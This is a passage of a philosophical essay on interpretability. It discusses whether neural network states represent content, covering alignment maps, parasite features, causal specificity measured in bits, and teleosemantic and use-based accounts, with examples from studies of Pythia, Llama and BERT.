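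Geiger and colleagues reply that the algorithm without the exception may explain more, because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it. This is plausible, but it means the best match doesn't determine the content by itself. Someone also has to justify preferring an algorithm that matches slightly less well.

### Almost any network matches almost any algorithm

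Inheriting content from an algorithm is informative only if most algorithms fail to match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is not so when the alignment map can be any reversible function. A rotation is one such function, but others can rearrange the possible states in arbitrarily complicated ways. The theorem has five assumptions:

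1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, which is true of all finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that makes the network give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

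These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but earlier work suggests that it usually holds for language models.

The proof constructs a map that recodes each natural state so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Any one coordinate is then enough to compute every variable in the algorithm. A swap joins coordinates from different inputs, usually into a combination that no single input produces. The map can turn such a combination back into any unused state, so the proof uses one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such states exist.

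An algorithm could first work out whether the country is in Asia, and answer about Japan if it is. No state in the country network holds the continent. But when a swap combines "in Asia" from a prompt about Japan with everything else from a prompt about France, an unrestricted map can put the network in a state that outputs "Tokyo". The map has then carried out the algorithm, and the network has only converted the result into a word. If any match with an algorithm were enough to give a network state content, part of the network would mean that the country is in Asia, and the same construction would give it countless other meanings.

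### Matches in untrained language models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They used the John and Mary task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second.

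Only the two larger models learn this task in training. With random weights, none of the four model sizes could do the task, yet the flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on all of them. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect accuracy before training and throughout it. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

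Sutter and colleagues used a small network with three layers of 16 numbers each for the "same or different" task. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the variables, but flexible maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy even when the network's weights were random.

The flexible maps failed to match the network to one algorithm, whose intermediate variable was a copy of the first object. Accuracy stayed at around 50%, about as good as guessing. A map trained on 1,000 examples exceeded 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million never exceeded 55%, even on its training data. The maps were probably too small to learn what the proof describes. Geiger and colleagues say that the necessary maps were strikingly difficult to find, which is true of this algorithm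 but not of the others.

### Allowing only linear maps

Rotations and other linear maps can turn and stretch a set of states, but they can't look up the right result for each combination. The best evidence for restricting maps in this way comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with the formula "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each say whether two inputs are equal. One algorithm first computes "p and q" and "q and r". Another first computes q and "p or r". Both always give the same answer, so we can't tell them apart by their ordinary outputs.

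Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, then tried to match both algorithms to each network. These are the approximate accuracies at the layer where training had placed the variables:

| Network trained to use | Map | Match with the algorithm it uses | Match with the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | rotation | 100% | 75% |
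| q, "p or r" | rotation | 100% | 65% |
| either | flexible | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm when flexible maps did not, but they can also fail to find a variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used rotations to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry gave the algorithm's answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of a model and 12.5% in another.

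The restriction would be a mistake if networks stored variables in non-linear formats. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols this way, with a vector's direction identifying each symbol and its length giving the symbol's position. However, they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

A bigger problem is that linear maps can also match variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an absurd grammar rule in which a verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". Suppose a state contains two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and later layers ignore it when choosing the verb. The second, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is positive and plural if n is negative. Since both subjects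 are singular, the state is (−1, 1) for "the man" and (1, 1) for "the woman".

Now describe each state with two new coordinates:

z₁ = g, z₂ = n + g

The man's coordinates are (−1, 0) and the woman's are (1, 2). If we replace only the man's z₁ with the woman's, we get (1, 0). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 0 − 1 = −1, so the verb becomes plural. Gender now seems to control the verb, but only because the map combines two numbers that the network keeps separate.

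Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a match a *parasite feature*. They found one for the man-and-woman rule in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They prove that linear maps can produce parasite features when one direction separates the inputs into groups with a wide enough gap between them and another direction controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The direction that controls the output can be one that the network normally uses, unlike the dormant direction in the dispute over the subspace illusion.

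Their second case, which researchers had taken seriously, is the carry in addition. In the sum 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add to 11, so a 1 carries to the tens. If we swap in "no carry" from another sum, the answer should become 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1-8B, but the slightly more powerful map seemed to succeed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. They could also use the difference between carry and no carry to change the sum by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would allow.

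### Demanding success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions. They argue that few of these matches explain anything, because a good explanation should let us predict what the network does in new situations. Similarly, a child who has learned to compare relations using faces should also be able to compare them using arrows.

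This requirement is good at excluding untrained networks. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even flexible maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, flexible maps still scored perfectly and rotations scored fairly well.

It works less well for choosing between algorithms in a trained network. In the task with p, q and r, the test inputs were newly generated numbers, and flexible maps still matched both algorithms. The parasite features also worked on held-out examples. A researcher therefore needs inputs that differ in kind, as arrows differ from faces, and not just new examples of the same kind.

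Average accuracy can also hide which inputs the match covers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then searches for groups of inputs with many links. A researcher can then claim a match for one group without claiming it for the rest.

### Charging for the map's complexity

Another option is to give a match less weight if it needs a more complicated map, as some researchers do with probes. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, but late in training one or two layers were enough. This suggests that training put the variable into a simpler format.

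However, researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy to trade for simplicity, despite years of debate about probes. Almost any penalty on complex maps would also fail to rule out parasite features, because their maps are barely more complicated than a rotation.

In its definition of a representation, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. A similar limit on alignment maps should rule out some parasite features, since these often have to stretch a small difference between inputs until it changes the output. It can't rule out all of them, because it still allows rotations, which don't lengthen vectors.

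### Following what later layers read

The problem with the man-and-woman rule is that later layers use n to choose the verb, while the map gets its information from g. We can therefore require that the direction that distinguishes the inputs is also the one later layers respond to. Geiger and colleagues similarly say that an algorithm is more likely to predict new behaviour if its variables correspond to states "native to how the system works".

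Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested this by moving states to many points in the two dimensions their map had found. For the carry, the original sums differed along one diagonal, but the model's answer changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions could line up. Removing the dimensions is a second check, though other parts of a network may compensate. Looking for unnatural states is less reliable here, because a parasite feature can move the network into a state it normally reaches from other inputs.

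This requirement excludes the parasite features that the other restrictions admit, but verifying it takes evidence beyond the match. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is. For example, a map that copied the country from D into A would pass every swap, although the network never reads D. A state should inherit a variable's meaning only if the network uses that state in the variable's role.

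Even a well-chosen map can test only algorithms that someone has proposed. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, yet researchers who used rotations to look for a carry found none in the places they checked. The model may store the carry in another format or place, or it may add by a method that doesn't use one.

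## Causal specificity: do different values have different effects?

An experimenter can learn something about a state's role without proposing an algorithm, by setting the state to many values and counting the different answers the network gives. This measures *causal specificity*, the degree to which different values of a cause produce different values of an effect. The idea comes from the philosophy of biology. Researchers also use "specificity" for a separate property, whether a state is active only when a concept is present.

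### The switch and the dial

A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, so both would pass the dependence test. But the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects among many stations.

The philosopher James Woodward used this example in 2010 to explain how causes differ in specificity. In Woodward's theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X. Both the switch and the dial are causes by this standard. A cause is specific to its effect if both have many possible values and each value of the cause leads to its own value of the effect. In the ideal case, no two positions of the dial give the same station, and every station has a position.

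The distinction matters in biology because of a dispute about genes. DNA is only one of many factors a cell needs to make a protein. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) takes up John Stuart Mill's puzzle of what, apart from our own interests, could justify calling some of these factors causes and others background. He answers that some factors make an *actual* difference, meaning that they vary within the population under study and their variation explains at least part of the variation in the effect. DNA sequences often vary while much of the machinery that reads them stays the same. Some of that machinery also varies, such as the enzymes that cut and rejoin RNA, but Waters considers DNA the more specific cause.

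The same reasoning applies to networks. On prompts about the four countries, G is always 1, so it makes no actual difference to the answers, although setting it to 0 would change all of them.

### Measuring specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to measure specificity and tried it on coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA. Their measure is the mutual information between a cause and its effect when an experimenter sets the cause:

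I(X̂; Y) = Σₓ P(x̂) Σᵧ P(y | x̂) log₂ [ P(y | x̂) / P(y) ]

The symbols have these meanings for a network:

- X is the state, and x is one of its values. The hat means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur.
- Y is the effect, here the network's top answer, and y is one possible answer.
- P(x̂) is the probability that the experimenter chooses the value x.
- P(y | x̂) is the probability of the answer y when the state is set to x.
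- P(y) is the overall probability of y across all the settings, which is Σₓ P(x̂) P(y | x̂).
- Σₓ and Σᵧ mean adding up over all values of x and y, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2.

The result is in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, two bits among four, and three bits among eight.

Suppose we give the country network the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and set A to France, Italy, Spain and Japan equally often. Setting A to France makes "Paris" certain, so P(y | x̂) is 1. Across all four settings, "Paris" comes up a quarter of the time, so P(y) is 1/4, and log₂(1 / (1/4)) is 2. The other three settings also give 2, so the average score is 2 bits. If we instead set G to 0 and 1 equally often, the answers are "unknown" and "Paris", each with an overall probability of 1/2, and the score is 1 bit. Setting S to 5 or 6 always gives "Paris", so both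 probabilities are 1 and the score is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

The table also gives the ordinary mutual information between each state and the answer for capital questions. We calculate it by observing both across prompts about the four countries, without setting the state. All figures are in bits.

| State | Values we set | Capital questions, observed only | Capital questions, state set | Language questions, state set |
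|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | four countries | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | four countries | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 5 and 6 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| K | four capitals | 2 | 2 | 0 |

D scores the same as A when the states are only observed, because both hold the same country. Setting the states reduces the scores of D and S to zero. It raises G's score from 0 to 1 bit, which is only half of the 2 bits needed to choose among four countries.

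On capital questions, A and K tie at 2 bits. Each of the four countries has its own capital, so four settings of either state lead to the same four answers. More capital questions would not break the tie, but language questions do, because K scores 0 on them. The scores for the two types of question need to stay separate, since averaging them would give K 1 bit, the same as G.

The measure counts different answers, whether or not they are right. If a faulty network answered "Rome" when A was France, "Madrid" when A was Italy, "Tokyo" when A was Spain and "Paris" when A was Japan, A would still score 2 bits. An interchange intervention would detect the fault, because it compares each answer with the one an algorithm gives.

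In a real network, a state is usually a long vector, and two prompts about France rarely produce the same one. An experimenter can record the vectors from several prompts about each country, treat all the vectors for one country as a single value, and patch each vector separately into a fixed prompt. With few trials, chance differences between the answers tend to make the score too high, so it's worth repeating the calculation with the country labels shuffled.

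### What else is held fixed

A scores 2 bits only when G is 1, just as the dial selects among stations only when the radio is on. If G is 0, every setting of A gives "unknown", so A scores 0.

Suppose we set both states independently and at random, again with a question about a capital. Half the answers are then "unknown", and each capital comes up an eighth of the time. The formula now gives both A and G 1 bit, so we can no longer tell the dial from the switch by their scores.

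The difference between A and G reappears when we score each state separately at each value of the other. A scores 2 bits when G is 1 and none when G is 0, while G scores 1 bit whichever country A holds. This means A can select an answer only when G is 1, but G can block an answer whatever A holds. A researcher who suspects that a state is a gate should report these conditional scores, because comparing only the averages can miss this difference.

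### Separating roles from words

With language questions, A can matter when K does not. The reverse is possible too. If the network also answered questions about past capitals, swapping K between a question about Japan today and one about Japan in 1800 would change the answer, and swapping A would not. Such a pair of opposite results is called a *double dissociation*, and it is good evidence that the two states have different functions.

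*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests for a double dissociation in Llama3-70B, an open language model. Each prompt had two complete lines of three words and a third line missing its last word. The third word of a line repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. The words were random, so familiar associations between them could not help, and the model gave the right word for 95% of 2,000 prompts.

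The researchers wanted to separate states that carry a word's role in the rule from states that carry the word itself. They did this by choosing two kinds of donor prompt, as in this example with invented words:

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Third line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | lamp river lamp | coin tree coin | sofa moon | sofa |
| Donor with another rule | river lamp lamp | tree coin coin | moon sofa | sofa |
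| Donor with the same rule | lamp river lamp | coin tree coin | moon sofa | moon |

The base and the donor with a different rule have the same answer, "sofa", so patching in a state that carries this word should change nothing. Patching a state that carries the role "repeat the second word" into the base should produce "moon", which is the right answer to neither prompt. The other donor has the same role as the base, so a state that carries the role should have no effect, while a state that carries the word should produce "moon".

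Yang and colleagues measured how much each patch raised the logit of the predicted word relative to that of the original answer, averaged over 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Patches for roles worked in early layers at the last word of each complete line, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patches for words worked in later layers at the end of the prompt. Relatively few attention heads accounted for the effects, and they formed three largely separate groups. The researchers propose that the early heads convert words into roles, the middle heads predict the next role, and the late heads retrieve the word with that role.

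The three groups also appear to be necessary for the task. On 20 new prompts, the researchers disabled the heads in each group separately, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for every group. When they instead started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of those heads to get the same effect.

The middle heads are mostly different from the standard *induction heads*, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the same word. Scores for the two kinds of head had a correlation of only 0.13. But the middle-head score had a correlation of 0.82 with a measure of how much each head contributes to *function vectors*, which earlier work had found to carry a task from examples to a new case. The middle heads are therefore largely ones that were already known, now described more informatively.

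The separation was incomplete. The early and middle heads produced similar outputs for different prompts mainly when the roles matched, but also to some extent when the words matched. Yang and colleagues accept that these heads don't represent perfectly abstract variables.

The design also doesn't separate two concepts, just as capital questions don't separate A and K. In every prompt, the rule's first variable is the first word of its line and its second variable is the second word, so a state that carries "the second variable" would behave exactly like one that carries "the word in second place". Rules of different shapes would help to separate them. For example, in a line that begins with the same word twice, the second variable first appears in third place.

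Yang and colleagues reported changes in logits, not bits. The role has two values here, so a state that carried it perfectly would get the highest possible score of 1 bit, the same as G. The score alone cannot distinguish them, even though G permits or blocks an answer while the role selects between two words in the prompt. The role also gives something like access in Newell's sense, because with the role fixed at "repeat the second word", changing the second word of the last line should change the answer. Yang and colleagues compare the late heads to a program that follows a pointer.

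### Necessity, sufficiency and independence

Researchers can also try to build a network so that its states have the right effects. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, proposed three criteria for this. They attach an extra module to an existing network. The module has one vector for each named concept, such as "climb" for an aircraft, and computes its output from these vectors alone. During training, it is penalised for violating the criteria:

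- *Necessity:* if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that would normally mean the concept is present should not change the output.
- *Sufficiency:* the separate contributions of the concepts that are present, added to the output when every vector is zero, should give the right output.
- *Independence:* the effect of all the concepts together should equal the sum of their separate effects.

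Necessity usually means that removing a cause removes its effect, but this version penalises any effect from a concept that is absent. Taken literally, it is in tension with causal specificity, because a state passes a specificity test only if the output changes when we set the state to values it does not have on the current prompt. Independence would be too strict for the country network, which outputs "Paris" only if K and G both have the right values. Gates normally work this way, so the output's dependence on G is no reason to doubt that K holds the capital.

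Rountree and colleagues' measurements are useful even without the criteria. They estimated what share of the concepts' total effect on the output came from concepts that were present. In an aircraft-control task with four concepts, two of them present at a time, an earlier design identified the concepts with 91.2% and 98.2% accuracy on two pairs of alternatives. But the concepts that were present accounted for only 50.0% of the effect, as expected if all four contributed equally. With the new design, that share rose to 94.5% with the criteria and 88.1% without them, so most of the gain came from the design.

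A second comparison used photographs of 200 bird species, and neither design was trained on the criteria. The new design scored 91.3% and an older one 41.6%, although both identified the birds' features with more than 97% accuracy. A network can therefore correctly identify a bird's yellow belly while mostly using other features to classify the species.

### Choosing the values and probabilities

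An experimenter can change a state's score without changing the network. If the country network covered eight countries instead of four, each with its own capital, A would score 3 bits. If we set A to France 97% of the time and to each of the other three countries 1% of the time, its score would fall to 0.24 bits, well below the 1 bit that G scores when we set each of its values equally often. The score also depends on which effect we choose. S scores 0 when the effect is the top answer, but would score 1 bit if the effect included the answer's probability.

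Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. They show that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its values. The score therefore depends on the question being asked, which the researcher can state in advance. Giving each value equal probability measures what a state could do, while using the frequencies in real prompts measures the actual difference it makes, in Waters's sense. A dormant state could score 2 bits with equal probabilities but 0 with natural frequencies, because it never varies in real prompts.

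Reporting both scores would expose such a state. It also helps to use only values that the network produces on real prompts. Neither step gives a state one true score, but an experimenter can still compare states fairly by testing them with the same questions and choosing their settings by the same rule.

### Degrees without a threshold

Real states rarely behave as neatly as A. Suppose that setting a state to a country produces the right capital 90% of the time and otherwise produces each of the other three capitals equally often. The state then scores 1.37 bits out of 2. The formula doesn't determine whether this is enough for the state to represent the country.

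One could reply that degrees are useful by themselves. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue in *Degrees of Token Causality* that people think about causes in degrees and that degrees help scientists choose which causes to cite. But their argument is about the causes of particular events, so it supports graded scores only indirectly.

A better reply is that the standard depends on the claim. Claiming that a state represents which of four equally likely countries a prompt names implies that the state distinguishes all four, which takes 2 bits. G has only two values, so it cannot meet this standard, but it does meet the standard for representing whether the prompt names a country. This provides part of what the dependence test lacked, a reason to prefer one description of G to another. Some cases will still be borderline, and 1.37 bits may be one of them, but G is not.

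This measure works only if the questions have enough different answers. If we ask which continent the country is in, three of the four settings of A give "Europe", so even a perfect A scores only 0.81 bits. Because the question itself can cause a low score, a researcher should work out the highest score it allows before attributing a low one to the state.

### States that work together

A network could store three copies of the country and answer according to the majority. If the prompt is about France and we set one copy to Japan, the other two still produce "Paris". Changing any one copy therefore scores 0 bits, while setting all three to the same country scores 2 bits. A researcher who tested only single states would conclude that the network doesn't use the country.

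The remedy is to set several states at once. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they disabled heads cumulatively instead of one by one. But 100 states form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody can try every combination in a large network. A learned rotation can find promising directions across many numbers at once, but it may find a parasite feature.

Mutual information doesn't penalize values of the cause that make no difference, so a larger group can again score well even if it includes irrelevant states. A and D together score 2 bits, although D contributes nothing, and a whole layer can score as highly as the one state in it that matters.

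Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that "specificity" has at least two meanings and that existing measures mostly capture only one. The measure in Bourrat's title is suited to the problem of large groups:

VI = H(X̂ | Y) + H(Y | X̂)

H(X̂ | Y) is the number of bits needed to identify the setting once the answer is known, and H(Y | X̂) is the number needed to identify the answer once the setting is known. VI is 0 only if settings and answers correspond one to one. On capital questions, VI is 0 for A. If we set A and D independently, there are 16 equally likely combinations but only four answers, so each answer leaves four possible combinations. Identifying the right one takes 2 bits, and VI is 2.

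G also scores 0 on VI, because its two settings correspond exactly to two answers. VI therefore excludes the unnecessary D but not G, which mutual information shows is too coarse. A researcher needs both measures to favour A over its gate and over a larger group that contains A.

### A more specific relay

Suppose an engineer replaces the sensor in a street lamp with one that reports four levels of daylight, and the controller responds with four levels of brightness. If we set the voltage to each of its four levels equally often, the voltage scores 2 bits, the same as A. Yet the electrician gives the same kind of explanation as for the simpler lamp. The extra values make a better relay, but Ramsey's objection still applies.

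The one-to-one measure can at least exclude some links in a chain. Suppose prompts can use either of two names for each country, such as "Japan" and "Nippon". The name in the prompt now has eight possible values, while A still has four. Both have 2 bits of mutual information with the answer, but VI is 1 for the name and 0 for A, because the answer determines the country but not which of its names the prompt used. This is a reason to prefer A to the input as a representation of the country. The measure doesn't distinguish A from an exact copy later on the same path.

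Claims about fine distinctions can still require specificity, but specificity is not enough to make a relay a representation. The formula describes only the effects of an experimenter setting the state, and it has no term for the source. If dirt covers the new sensor and it signals dusk at noon, the voltage still scores 2 bits.

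## Conditions on content: error, function, use and combination

A dirty sensor that signals dusk at noon seems to be wrong about the light. Calling it wrong assumes that its voltage has *content*, meaning that the voltage stands for a certain level of light even when the actual level is different. Causal specificity doesn't establish whether a state has content, because it measures only the state's effects.

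The country network can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its prompt is "The capital of Spa is", and it reacts to "Spa" as it does to "Spain". A is Spain, G is 1, K is Madrid, and the output is "Madrid". The right output is "unknown", because Spa is a town in Belgium, not a country. Most people would say that A is wrong. But one could reply that this value of A has always meant "Spain or Spa", in which case A is correct.

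The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this difficulty the *disjunction problem*. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that usually occurs when a person sees a dog. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state, why does the state represent dogs rather than dogs and badly lit horses?

Correlation can't determine what a state represents. Suppose A takes the value Spain on 100 prompts, of which 98 name Spain and two name Spa. The description "the prompt names Spain" is true of 98 prompts, and "the prompt names Spain or Spa" is true of all 100. If content were whatever description fits best, A would represent "Spain or Spa", and its response to Spa would not be an error. We could add any exception to the description in this way, so no state could ever be wrong. The same problem arises if a state inherits its content from an algorithm,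 because we can write the exception into the algorithm.

The problem affects practical work too. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, discusses a hypothetical vector that is active for pictures of horses and for some pictures of cows at night. A researcher might conclude that the vector has two meanings, when in fact the network has mistaken the cows for horses. An engineer who wants to fix the network needs to know which explanation is right, because a mistake calls for more training on cows, while a second meaning calls for a new label on the vector.

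### Error

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses the same three criteria for representation as Geiger and colleagues: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The last criterion matters because people cite representations to explain a network's failures as well as its successes.

Her example is a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it has treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Harding proposes a test for such explanations:

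1. Train several probes for the property, here the part of speech. Use only probes that are plausible stand-ins for how later layers process the state, such as small linear ones.
2. Edit the state so that every probe's prediction moves closer to the true label, "noun".
3. Check that probes for other properties still give about the same predictions as before.
4. Let the network continue from the edited state, and see whether its output improves in the way the explanation predicts.

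Harding measures how close a probe's prediction is to the true label by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. When the true label is certain, the divergence is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives that label. Suppose an edit to BERT's state for "waltzes" raises the probe's probability for the true label, "noun", from 0.1 to 0.8. The divergence then falls from 3.32 bits to 0.32. If the edit also makes BERT more confident that the sentence is grammatical, the original state had misrepresented "waltzes".

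The improvement has to be of the expected kind, because an edit may disturb something else. Harding requires the same of tests for use. Suppose a model is completing "the man with the children" and we remove the information about whether the subject is singular. The model should become unsure whether to continue with "is" or "are". If it switches to "was", we have changed something about tense.

In the country network, the correct value of A on the prompt about Spa is "nothing". Patching in this value empties K, and the network outputs no word instead of "Madrid", because G is still 1. If we also set G to 0, it outputs "unknown", so the test finds that both A and G were in error. The test also separates the two states, because G can be wrong about whether a prompt names a country but not about which country it names. Correcting D never changes the output, and correcting S never changes the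 word.

However, someone has to supply the true label for the test. The researcher also specifies the task to which Harding's criteria are relative. Someone who thinks A means "Spain or Spa" could accept every result above and still say that A was right. On this view, the mistake came later, when the network computed K as if A could only mean Spain.

The street lamp also passes the test. If we clean the dirty sensor, or set its wire to 3 volts at noon, the lamp turns off as it should. So anyone who agrees with Ramsey that a mere relay represents nothing must require more of a representation than the possibility of error.

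The criterion may also exclude too much. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map of Toronto on which only the highways are correct, and a driver who systematically misreads a perfect map will reliably get lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for the paper's own account of belief, which already requires accuracy.

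Yetman's maps are a stronger objection to the test than to the criterion. They show that correcting a state may not improve behaviour, because the task may not depend on the part that was wrong. But Harding's criterion requires only that errors be possible, and the highway map contains errors.

### Function

Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and other philosophers proposed that a state's content depends on its function, and that its function depends on its history. Their theories, known as *teleosemantics*, provide a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of label. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive, which is why we have hearts. The thumping noise it makes is a by-product. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating horses even when a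 cow triggers it.

If the country network had learned from thousands of prompts about Spain and none about Spa, training would have strengthened the connections that set A to Spain because they led to correct answers about Spain. The reaction to "Spa" would have contributed nothing, like the thumping of the heart, so A would mean Spain and the reaction to "Spa" would be an error. If the training text had instead been full of cut-off questions, so that "Spa" was usually the start of "Spain" and training rewarded the answer "Madrid", the reaction to "Spa" would be part of what training selected, and it would be much harder to call it an error.

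To apply this condition, a researcher has to study the training as well as the finished network. One test is to retrain the network without the examples that supposedly gave a state its function and see whether the state still develops. This is feasible for small networks but very expensive for large ones.

The condition gives a reason to prefer one description of G over another. G helps because it lets the network answer "unknown" at the right times, so its function is to indicate whether the prompt names a country. D has no effect on the output, so training can't have kept it for the information it carries. Real networks also contain by-products. For example, Ravichander and colleagues found information about tense in networks that didn't need it for their task.

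The best-known objection to such theories is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact physical copy of a person. Swampman behaves just like the original but has no history of selection, so classical teleosemantics implies that nothing in his brain is about anything. The country network has the same problem, since nobody trained it. Landau and Keren describe a reply by Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first. Once he interacts with the world and learns from the results, his states acquire functions and therefore content. Functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution. A in the country network would then have a function, because we designed it to hold the country, but so would the sensor in the street lamp.

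If learning can give states functions, training may do so for language models. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think it does. Rhee (2026) summarises their view in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. A state refers to something in the world if it has the right causal and informational relation to that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also argue that training is the kind of selection that teleosemantics requires.

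It is hard to say what training selects for. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the first phase of training rewards only good predictions of text, so it puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. A speaker in the forum dialogue concludes that a model that writes something false may be doing well by the standard it was trained to meet. Suppose many people online confused Spa with Spain. A model that predicted their posts perfectly would write "Madrid", and every state involved would be doing what training had selected it to do.

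Harding adds that models are trained in several phases with different goals. A state might therefore have one function from training to predict text and another from later training to give helpful answers. Harding also says it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count alongside these phases.

Training seems enough to give some states functions, but those functions may be narrower than people assume. One can fairly easily argue that training gave a state the function of indicating which country a prompt names, because that fact is in the text and helps to predict what comes next. To argue that the state's function is to track facts about the country itself, one would have to show that tracking those facts, and not just what people write about them, improved the model's predictions.

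One reader of the dialogue rejected functions and proposed judging a state by the predictions it leads to. If someone sees a cow at night and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, they have made a mistake. If they think brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, their state means "horse or cow at night". This test does not depend on history, and it gives a clear result for Spa. The network processes the prompt exactly as it would process one about Spain, without adjusting for the town, so its later stages use A as a representation of Spain.

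### Use across several tasks

The reader's proposal shifts attention from what causes a state to its *consumers*, the later parts of the network that take the state as input and use it. Yetman develops this idea into four conditions. A state represents a feature if:

- it carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit that information, so that its behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits the content;
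- exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances;
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman illustrates these with the map of Toronto. A person who uses the map only to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but its owner does nothing that depends on that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink. A map should also help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

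For this last reason, Yetman disagrees with Harding about defining representation relative to one task. If a state represents the country, this should help explain the network's behaviour on every task in which the country matters. The obvious test is to patch the state in each of these tasks and check whether all the answers change to fit the new country. A passes this test, but K fails it because its consumers use it as a representation of the capital.

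This condition also explains part of the difference between A and the voltage in the street lamp. The voltage has one consumer, which uses it for one thing. If the same voltage also closed the blinds in an office and set the exposure of a camera, it would be more useful to say that it stands for the level of daylight, because that one description would cover all three effects. Ramsey could still answer that a relay with three outputs is still only a relay. The difference is one of degree, and I don't think the use condition can make it more than that.

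A network could also give robust answers without representing anything in Yetman's sense, by storing a long list of inputs with the right output for each. He uses two experiments to argue that language models don't always work this way. In one, researchers trained a small GPT model to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, and at its best 99.99% of its moves were legal. They then retrained it on data with a quarter of the possible games removed. In tests that included games from that quarter, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, which a list of memorised games couldn't achieve.

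In the other experiment, researchers gave a model 60 examples that matched colour names with numerical codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code was wrong but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. When they matched codes and names at random, it scored 13%. The model apparently used the structure of the examples, though the scores are low and the experiment doesn't show which states carried that structure.

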